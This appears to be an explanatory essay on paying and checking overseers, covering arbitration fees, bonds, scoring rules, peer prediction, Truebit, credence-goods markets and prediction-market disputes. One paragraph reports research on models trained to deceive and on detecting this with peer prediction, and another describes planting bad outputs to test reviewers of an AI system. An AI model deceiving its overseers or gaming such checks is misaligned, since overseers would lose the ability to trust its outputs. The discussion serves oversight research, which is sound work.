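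Delay is counted only from the last hearing or submission, so the fee cuts don't discourage unnecessary hearings. To discourage those, the ICC relies mainly on fee scales based on the amount in dispute. The Court sets the fee within the scale at the end of the case, based partly on the time the arbitrators spent, so a longer case can still earn them more.

ICC's guideline fees also rise as a case progresses. An arbitrator can expect 35% of the minimum fee after the first case-management conference, the full minimum after a major hearing, and the average fee after a final decision. If the minimum were $20,000 and the average $50,000, an arbitrator whose case settled just after the first conference would earn $7,000. The settlement would also spare the arbitrator most of the work, but an arbitrator with no other paid work would earn more if the case continued.

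### Why paying for speed alone damages care

A client can judge how quickly an overseer decides more easily than how carefully. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs like this, in which several tasks compete for a worker's attention and the employer can measure some better than others. A strong reward for the tasks that are easier to measure draws effort away from the rest.

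Suppose one more hour of checking would lower the chance of a wrong decision by two percentage points. If a wrong decision would cost the client 10,000, the hour is worth 200 to the client. The client can't see whether the overseer does the check, but offers a bonus of 50 for every hour saved. An overseer who was willing to check now loses 50 by doing so. If the overseer skips the check, the client gains, say, 60 from the earlier decision, pays the 50 bonus and unknowingly gives up the 200.

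The client could reward both care and speed, or reward neither. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the second option to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to incentives. The client could also divide the job between one person who keeps the timetable and another, on a fixed wage, who weighs the evidence.

The ICC Court reads every draft award before approving it and considers both quality and timeliness when it sets the arbitrator's fee. Because the deadline applies to the first draft, even if the Court rejects it, an arbitrator paid only for timeliness could submit a poor draft just to meet it. To discourage this, the Court may also take into account delays in submitting a revised version.

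Pay is only one tool. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay towards ones in which firms rely heavily on non-financial tools. Fixing the number of rounds in a debate is one such tool.

### Bonds and clawback

A client can also make an overseer risk losing money already earned. Becker and Stigler proposed this in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) as a way to keep police and other enforcers honest. An enforcer would post a bond on taking the job, receive the income from it while employed, and get it back at retirement. Anyone dismissed for misconduct would forfeit it. The bond costs an honest enforcer little, as long as the employer doesn't make false accusations.

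The bond must be larger when detection is less likely. In the earlier example of profitable delay, an idle overseer gained 600 from a needless round, and the client noticed 2% of such rounds. To deter the overseer, the potential loss had to reach 600/0.02, or 30,000. The overseer already stood to lose 20,000 in future business, so a bond would have to cover the other 10,000, which is twice the whole fee for a five-round case.

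Many capable overseers could not afford a bond that large. Clawback, in which the client takes back pay after discovering misconduct, requires no money up front but puts less at risk. Even the entire 5,000 fee from one case would add only 100 to the expected loss from a needless round, half the additional 200 needed to deter the overseer. If the client instead held back 1,000 per case, the total would reach the required 10,000 by the tenth case.

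A pension works in much the same way, because it grows over a career. In *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, Johnsen and Marcus (2020) apply the theory to American police officers, whose state and city pension funds they describe as badly underfunded. An officer who doubts that the pension will be paid has less to lose by misbehaving.

In theory, a client could save money on checking by demanding an enormous bond. If one violation in 10,000 is detected, a potential loss of 6 million would deter a gain of 600. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that some economic models lead naturally to this "burn them in oil" solution, but that ideas of fairness and constitutional limits restrain governments from using it. Wrongful forfeitures also make large bonds expensive for the client. If an honest overseer had a 1% chance per case of wrongly losing a 10,000 bond, the client would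 have to pay about 100 more per case to make the job worth taking. A client who keeps forfeited bonds also gains by making accusations, so someone else should decide whether the overseer broke the rules.

A bond that the overseer forfeits if later evidence overturns a verdict can also discourage early closure. But it may create a new interest in delay, because an overseer who fears losing 10,000 over an honest mistake will want more rounds than the case is worth, especially if the client pays for them.

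Becker and Stigler also considered letting enforcers share in victims' compensation. An enforcer would then lose income by ignoring an offence. But this pays enforcers per finding, which gives them a reason to accuse innocent people.

### Paying for accuracy when the truth comes out

A client who will eventually learn the right answer can pay the overseer for being close to it, but the choice of formula matters. One rule pays 1,000 times the probability the overseer gave to the correct answer. Another starts at 1,000 and deducts 1,000 times the square of the error. If an overseer thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true and reports that, and the claim proves true, the error is 0.3 and the deduction is 90.

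| Probability reported | Expected pay, proportional rule | Expected pay, squared-error rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 750 |
| 70% | 580 | 790 |
| 90% | 660 | 750 |
| 100% | 700 | 700 |

The proportional rule rewards the overseer for claiming to be certain. Under the squared-error rule, an overseer who is 70% sure expects to earn the most by reporting 70%, because the deduction grows faster than the error. Economists call this a proper scoring rule, meaning that no report has a higher expected score than an honest one. The logarithmic score in the New York experiment is also proper.

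Accuracy pay also gives the overseer a reason to hold useful rounds. Suppose another round would raise the overseer's confidence to 90% with probability two-thirds and lower it to 30% with probability one-third. Expected pay under the squared-error rule would then rise from 790 to 870, whereas a round that provided no new information would leave it at 790. An overseer on a flat fee wouldn't spend 400 worth of effort to gain 80. With cost-matched pay, the client covers that effort, so even a small reward for accuracy makes the useful round worthwhile.

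This combination can still produce too many rounds. The overseer would hold a round that raised their expected pay by 5, even if it cost the client 400. To prevent this, the overseer must bear the cost of each round and the reward for accuracy must be as large as the client's own stake in the answer, so that the overseer weighs another round as the client would.

However, larger accuracy payments make the overseer's income riskier. If the client multiplied them by five, the useful round would just cover its cost of 400, but an honest overseer who reported 70% would receive 4,550 if the claim were true and 2,550 if it were false. A cautious overseer might refuse the job or demand a higher fee. The client also can't pay until the truth is known, which may take years.

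### Paying for agreement when it doesn't

When nobody will ever learn the right answer, a client could still ask two overseers and pay them if they agree. But an overseer with unusual evidence would then expect to earn more by reporting what most people expect. Peer prediction adjusts the payments so that each overseer can expect to earn the most by being honest, provided the others are honest too.

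In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested such a scheme in an online game. Each group of players visited a house of one of two equally likely types. M&M's made up 20% of the sweets at one type and 70% at the other, and the rest were gummy bears. Each player privately received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown compared each report with another player's and paid as follows.

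| Player's report | Other player reports M&M's | Other player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player who gets M&M's has reason to think the house has many of them, and can put the chance that another player gets them too at 59%. If the others are honest, this player earns $0.92 on average by telling the truth and $0.67 by lying. A player who gets gummy bears earns $0.90 by telling the truth and $0.57 by lying. The scheme therefore works if everyone expects honesty. But if all the players say "M&M's" whatever they receive, they each get $1.50.

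By the end, players had settled on all reporting M&M's in about 46% of games and on all telling the truth in only about 5%. Gao and colleagues then tried two four-player versions that made unanimous agreement unstable or unprofitable. Hardly any groups settled on a unanimous answer, but none settled on honesty either. When players instead received a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds told the truth throughout.

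Flat pay may not work in real oversight as it did for those players, who acted alone and could see their sweet without effort. An overseer has to work to find out what is true. Coordination is still a danger, because overseers who expect one another to approve a routine case can all collect the reward for agreeing without reading the file.

### Self-resolving markets

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a scheme in which forecasters earn nothing by all repeating the same answer. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the final forecast is used in place of the true outcome, and earlier forecasters earn money according to how much closer they moved the market to it. The last few forecasters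 receive a flat fee instead.

If the previous forecast was q, the new one is p and the final one is r, the new forecaster's score is

r ln(p/q) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose a forecaster moves the market from 50% to 70%. If it closes at 80%, the score is about 0.167, which pays 167 at a rate of 1,000 per point. If it closes at 40%, the forecaster loses about 172. Someone who repeats the 50% gets zero either way.

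The flat fee protects the scheme from manipulation. The final forecaster reads the earlier forecasts, so someone near the end could profit by exaggerating to shift the final forecast. If enough people with independent evidence forecast in between, their information outweighs the exaggeration. To average 20 forecasters on performance pay and five on the flat fee, the organiser would set a 4% (1/25) chance of closing after each forecast.

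This design also removes two reasons to delay. No forecaster decides when the market closes, and a forecaster on performance pay doesn't earn more by adding a forecast that changes nothing. However, because the market closes at random, it may close while important evidence is still missing or stay open after the answer is clear.

The mathematical guarantee requires forecasters to start from the same beliefs and have independent evidence. Ten auditors who all rely on the same faulty instrument would push the market towards the same wrong answer and earn money for it. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also calls the final forecaster "extremely powerful" and says it is difficult to open such a market to everyone. One reason might be that someone could trade early under one name and return later under another.

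### Do these schemes work in practice?

Srinivasan and colleagues left testing to later researchers. Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 schemes for eliciting honest answers when the asker doesn't know the truth, and found limited and generally weak evidence that they work. In one test covered by the review, self-resolving markets were about as accurate as ordinary prediction markets, and in another they were slightly less accurate.

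Some of the more encouraging experiments told people that honesty would pay but didn't explain the formula. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, Lehmann's review, describes one in which people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those who really had to donate gave 44%. A third group, told that a scoring system rewarded truthful answers, said 47%. The promise may have worked because people believed it, whether or not the formula rewarded honesty. Professional overseers would probably study the formula, as the players in the sweets game could.

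AI models can also be scored this way. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards a model when its answer helps a separate "expert" model predict what a third model will say. If the expert gave the third model's answer a 20% chance beforehand and 60% afterwards, the first model scores ln(60/20), or about 1.1. In one experiment, retraining with a very small expert restored most of the truthfulness lost by a model about 60 times its size that had been trained to deceive. AI judges that rated answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with size gaps of more than 100 times.

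These results are promising for clients whose judges are weaker than the systems they judge. However, Qiu and colleagues' proof assumes either that the models start with the same beliefs or that the client uses a large and varied group of models. It also assumes that each model has one private answer to report. Models trained on similar data may also share an easy shortcut, and could learn to agree on that instead.

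Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a general-purpose payment scheme that uses only evaluators' reports can't guarantee that honesty will pay best. For example, students grading one another's essays could agree on marks by looking only at length, and such a scheme can't distinguish this from careful grading.

In "Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth" (2016), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose paying a flat amount for most cases and comparing a random sample with a trusted evaluator's verdict. If careful work costs an overseer 400 and earns 2,000 more than a guess when checked, the client must check at least 20% of cases to make careful work worthwhile. Peer-prediction schemes instead base pay on how an overseer's reports compare with those of colleagues. The researchers showed that using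 any of the general-purpose schemes they knew of for the unchecked cases would not reduce the number of checks needed to make honesty the best choice for the whole group. An overseer on flat pay is tempted only to save effort, while one paid for agreement must also give up the reward for matching colleagues who have all chosen the easy answer.

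## Who should choose, pay and check the overseer?

A client who can't find a fee that works can instead change who chooses the overseer, who pays it and who checks its work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contract to evaluate a developer's models brings in a profit of 100,000 a year. If the developer hires the evaluator, a favourable report might raise the evaluator's chance of getting next year's contract from 50% to 90%, which makes leniency worth 40,000. If an outside body instead assigns evaluators at random from a list of 20, each has a 5% chance of getting that developer next year whatever it reports, so leniency earns it nothing.

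A developer that pays its evaluator directly can put pressure on it by questioning the invoice, paying late or offering extra work, even if the developer had no say in the choice. Pooled payment, in which all developers pay into a fund that pays the evaluators, removes that power. Pooling isn't enough by itself, because a developer that still chooses its evaluator can pick one with a reputation for leniency. The audit experiment in Gujarat combined pooled payment with random assignment.

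Neither reform stops an overseer from padding the hours, and random assignment can make padding more attractive. In the earlier example of profitable delay, an idle overseer gained 600 from a needless round but faced an expected loss of 400 in future business. An overseer that gets its work by lottery has no future business to lose this way, so it keeps the full 600 unless the assigning body checks the bills and removes firms that pad them. A flat fee, which Gujarat also used, avoids the problem.

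### Secret deals

A party that can't openly reward its overseer for leniency may still do so secretly. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) argued that coalitions within an organisation can considerably reduce supervisors' effort and the information that passes through the hierarchy.

If a report of a fault would cost a developer 50,000, the developer would pay up to that amount to suppress it. The client can prevent this by paying the overseer at least 50,000 for reporting the fault. If bribes are so hard to hide that the overseer would keep only 60% of their value, 30,000 is enough. But paying per finding gives the overseer a reason to invent faults, so the client also has to demand evidence that the overseer can't fabricate.

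*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes deals in which an overseer agrees to misreport what they found from deals in which they agree to stop looking. The second kind is harder to prove because it produces no false evidence. Assigning overseers shortly before each inspection leaves less time to arrange either kind.

### Rivals who hold the information

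An intermediary that earns its income from attention and has no competitors can take all the benefit a user would get from learning something. Knoepfle (2020), in *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, showed that competition can lead sources to reveal everything in the shortest possible time.

In the model, each source knows part of the answer. In every round, all the sources announce their offers, and the user either pays a small cost to visit one of them or stops and decides. No source can make binding promises about later rounds. Each offers some probability of revealing everything it knows, and otherwise reveals nothing.

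Suppose a user is estimating a quantity, and their loss is the square of their error. The expected loss starts at 1, and all the available information together would reduce it to 1/3, a gain of 2/3. Each visit to a source adds 0.01 to the loss. A single source can hold this user for 67 visits on average, which cancels the entire gain. If two sources each hold half the information, the second to reveal its half reduces the loss only from 1/2 to 1/3. Neither source can therefore get more than about 17 visits, which would cancel that gain of 1/6. The table applies the formulas in Knoepfle (2024), a later version of *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, to the same information divided equally among more sources.

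| Number of sources | Average visits in total | Share of the gain the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | None |
| 2 | 33 | 50% |
| 4 | 27 | 60% |
| 10 | 24 | 64% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second source. The user never keeps everything in this example, because each source still knows something the others don't. If two sources both know the full answer, one visit is enough. A user can sometimes do better with sources that know less in total but overlap more.

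The result requires each source's information to be worth more when the others have revealed less. Knoepfle gives an example in which this fails. Two coins are tossed, each of two sources knows how one of them landed, and the user wants to know whether the coins match. Knowing one result is useless without the other, so after the first source has revealed its coin, the second can demand attention equal to the full value of the answer. The user expects this, so never visits the first source. A similar problem could arise if one security tester knew that a flaw existed and another knew whether an attacker could reach it.

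Competition helps in Knoepfle's model because a source can win a visit only by offering the user something useful. The sources also have no stake in what the user decides, and the user chooses between them. Credit-rating agencies, by contrast, compete for business from the borrowers they judge.

When sources do care about the decision, the results depend more on the rules. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) considers senders who must all agree before an inquiry can stop. Under this rule, adding senders or making their interests more opposed produces more information. But the receiver, whom they are trying to persuade, can't leave early in this version of the model, so more information could also mean more delay. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026) divides a fixed budget between two opposing senders and finds that the receiver gains from competition in only some of the possible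 outcomes. At one division of the budget, two outcomes are equally good for the senders, but only one makes the receiver better off.

A tax on advertising is a poor substitute for a rival source. Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), in *Getting the Agent to Wait*, point out that a flat-rate tax need not change how an intermediary holds users' attention. A 50% tax halves the income from every plan, so the most profitable plan stays the same. In their model, an intermediary that must give everyone the same information reveals it faster than one that can personalise it, but some users leave less certain of the answer.

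### Paying opposed advocates

A client can also create competition by hiring people to argue opposite sides. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why this can work better than hiring one impartial investigator when pay depends only on the final decision.

Suppose the client will change course only after seeing evidence for one side and none for the other. Searching for evidence on each side costs 10 and succeeds half the time. An investigator who searches one side has a 50% chance of getting the client to change course. Searching both sides costs 20 and still gives only a 50% chance, because the client won't change course if both searches succeed. Therefore, no reward tied to the decision can persuade a single investigator to do the second search.

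Two advocates will do both searches if the client pays each slightly more than 40 when the decision goes their way. Each has a 25% chance of finding evidence while the opponent finds none, so the expected reward just covers the cost of searching. An advocate who prolongs the case without finding anything earns nothing extra.

*Partisan Advocates* extends this work to contracts that pay for the information itself, and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. The client could save more by letting the second advocate wait to see what the first finds, but the decision would take longer. Advocates have a reason to hide evidence that hurts their side, so the method works best when the opponent can find the same evidence independently. The client also has to decide how to pay whoever judges the case.

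### Second opinions

A patient or car owner who doubts an expert can ask another, but usually has to pay for a new diagnosis. *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky, 1993) found that customers shopping around is more likely to keep experts honest when searching and diagnosis cost little, and reputation is more likely to do so when they cost a lot.

If customers expect every expert to be honest, they have no reason to seek a second opinion. But if nobody seeks one, experts can recommend the expensive treatment without losing business, so honesty doesn't last. *Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025) traces this puzzle to Wolinsky's model.

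In Liu and Moriya's solution, people also shop around for an expert who suits them. A patient looking for a doctor with a better manner may discover by accident that the first doctor recommended unnecessary surgery. Suppose a mechanic earns 100 for an honest minor repair and 150 for falsely claiming that the customer needs a major one. If everyone accepts an honest recommendation, lying earns less on average than honesty once more than a third of the customers who hear the false claim try another mechanic.

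Making it easier to find a suitable expert can increase cheating. A website that screens out unavailable or distant mechanics leaves customers happier with the first one they meet, so fewer of them get a second opinion. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found in *Search and competition in expert markets* that lower search costs can increase both cheating and prices, although competition forces every expert to be honest once those costs are low enough. A client who buys second opinions should probably order some of them at random instead of waiting until something looks wrong.

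### When sellers of credence goods are honest

An expert who diagnoses a problem and sells the cure has a reason to exaggerate the problem. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. The difference is consistent with experts overtreating people who can't judge their advice, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

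Dulleck and Kerschbamer identify three conditions that together are enough to make sellers honest:

- customers are alike in their risk of a serious problem and in how much they value a cure
- customers stay with the expert who diagnosed them, because going elsewhere would cost too much
- customers can verify which treatment they received, or the seller is liable if the treatment doesn't work

Suppose a minor repair costs a garage 100 and a major one 400. If customers can verify the work, the garage will be honest when it earns the same profit on both, for example by charging 150 and 450. If it charged 600 for the major repair, it would make a profit of 200 on that repair and 50 on the minor one, so it would recommend the major repair to everyone. Cost-matched pay for overseers uses the same principle.

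If customers can tell only whether the car runs, the garage could charge for a major repair and do a minor one. Holding the garage liable if the car still doesn't run, and having it charge the same price for either repair, solves this. If 20% of cars need the major repair, the average cost is 160, and a garage that charges 160 for every car gains nothing by exaggerating the repair needed.

The single price breaks down if customers can easily go elsewhere. A rival could offer only minor repairs for, say, 120, and attract the owners of cars with small problems. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's formula implies that this would happen in this example if a diagnosis cost less than 240. Some garages would then specialise in minor repairs and send away customers who need major ones. These garages are honest because they don't profit from major repairs, but one customer in five pays for two diagnoses.

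Diagnosis can also be deliberately separated from cure. A doctor who doesn't own the pharmacy gains nothing by prescribing more drugs, and an AI red-teaming firm that doesn't sell defences gains nothing by exaggerating the need for them. But the client pays for some duplicated work and has to watch for secret commissions between the firm that tests and the firm that sells defences. A tester paid by the day can also still gain by looking for faults for too long.

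In theory, either verification or liability should be enough to make sellers efficient. In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) found that liability made a large difference but verification only a small one. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient when sellers weren't liable. This suggests that having AI evaluators publish a list of the tests they ran may do less good than holding them liable for what they missed.

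### Checkers who never find anything

A checker who is paid only for finding errors has little reason to look when errors are rare. If one computation in 100,000 contains an error and finding it pays $1,000, a check that costs $1 earns an average of one cent. A flat payment for each check doesn't help, because the checker can collect it without looking.

People who run cryptocurrency networks call a version of this the verifier's dilemma. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes how participants called miners competed to add the next batch of transactions on Ethereum and were also supposed to check one another's work for free. A miner who spent time checking fell behind, while one who skipped the checks risked building on an invalid batch.

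Teutsch and Reitwießner designed a system called Truebit, which lets people pay strangers to do large computations and plants errors for checkers to find. It works as follows:

1. A customer posts a task and pays for the computation, plus a tax that funds a jackpot.
2. The system picks a solver by lottery. The solver prepares a right answer and a wrong one, and publishes a coded fingerprint of each, which fixes both answers without revealing them.
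3. A random draw that only the solver can see determines which answer to submit. About once in 1,000 tasks, it requires the wrong one.
4. Checkers redo the computation and decide whether to challenge the answer, without seeing one another's decisions.
5. If someone challenges a planted error, the solver proves that the draw required it and supplies the right answer. The challengers share the jackpot.
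6. If the error wasn't planted, the solver and the challenger repeatedly narrow their disagreement until one step of the computation remains. The Ethereum network checks that step, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

The last stage can be quick. If each round divides the disputed part into ten, a computation of a million steps takes six rounds.

The jackpot must be large enough to cover the checks that find nothing. Suppose a check costs $1 and the jackpot is $6,000. When the error is planted, the solver automatically counts as one challenger, and each additional challenger halves everyone's share.

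| Outside checkers | Each one's share of a jackpot | Average earnings per check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,000 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $1,500 | $1.50 |
| 3 | $750 | $0.75 |

Two outside checkers would take part, and a third would lose money. With two, the system would pay out $4,500 for every 1,000 tasks, or $4.50 to protect a computation that might cost $1. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that the tax would have to be 500–5,000% of the task's cost.

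The shrinking shares stop a checker from gaining by challenging under several names, but they also allow sabotage. Someone who wanted a false answer accepted could challenge a planted error a hundred times, make the jackpot almost worthless and drive the other checkers away. Truebit defends against this by having checkers choose tasks at random, so that a saboteur can't predict which ones they will skip. With an average of five honest checkers per task, the chance that a given task has none is below 1%.

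*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) objected that checkers might still be tempted not to check. It proposed choosing several solvers, requiring an answer from each, and investigating when they disagree. This replaces TrueBit's occasional jackpots with steadier pay.

Airports test baggage screeners with fake threats but don't pay a jackpot for catching them. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener stops the bag, the software displays a message that it was a test. If not, it records a miss. Screeners earn a wage either way, but their employer can see who is attentive.

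A client could test someone who reviews an AI system's outputs in the same way. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time. If the client plants one bad output in every 100, a reviewer who reads 5,000 outputs will see about 50 planted ones, and catching 45 of those suggests a detection rate of roughly 90%. The planted outputs have to resemble real failures, or reviewers will learn to recognise the tests. The client also has to remove any that the reviewer misses.

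### Making people pay to disagree

Truebit's deposits discourage frivolous challenges as well as false answers. Two other blockchain systems, UMA and Kleros, also charge people who start disputes, but they rely on human votes because a computer can't settle the questions they handle.

UMA settles bets for Polymarket, a prediction market. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless another person posts an equal bond to dispute it within a set time. If the dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's digital token decide it. The winner gets their bond back, plus half of the loser's.

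With bonds of $750, a successful disputer gains $375 and an unsuccessful one loses $750, so disputing pays only for someone who is more than two-thirds sure of winning. This deters people from disputing just to collect the reward. It does little to deter a trader with $100,000 at stake, and it may shut out a trader who is right but has only $50 at stake.

Kleros, an online arbitration service, pays its jurors per dispute and draws them at random from people who have deposited its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, while the others lose part of their deposit. Either side can appeal by paying for a larger panel, so an unclear ruling can bring in more fees. But Kleros draws the new panel at random too, so the jurors who caused the appeal receive little of the extra money.

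Two Polymarket disputes in 2025 exposed a different conflict. In March, UMA's voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not yet signed one. News outlets reported that one large holder had cast about a quarter of the votes through several accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that its users had expected a different result but refused to refund them. In July, after more than $200 million of trading, the voters ruled that Volodymyr Zelensky had not worn a suit, although several news organisations had described his outfit as one.

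The bonds could not have prevented either controversy, because they apply only to the people who propose and dispute answers. A voter can also bet on the question, which amounts to contingent pay and may be worth far more than the reward for voting. The rulings don't prove that anyone voted to win a bet, since the wording of both questions left room for honest disagreement. UMA could bar voters from ruling on questions they have bet on, but it would struggle to enforce this while people can vote and trade through anonymous accounts.
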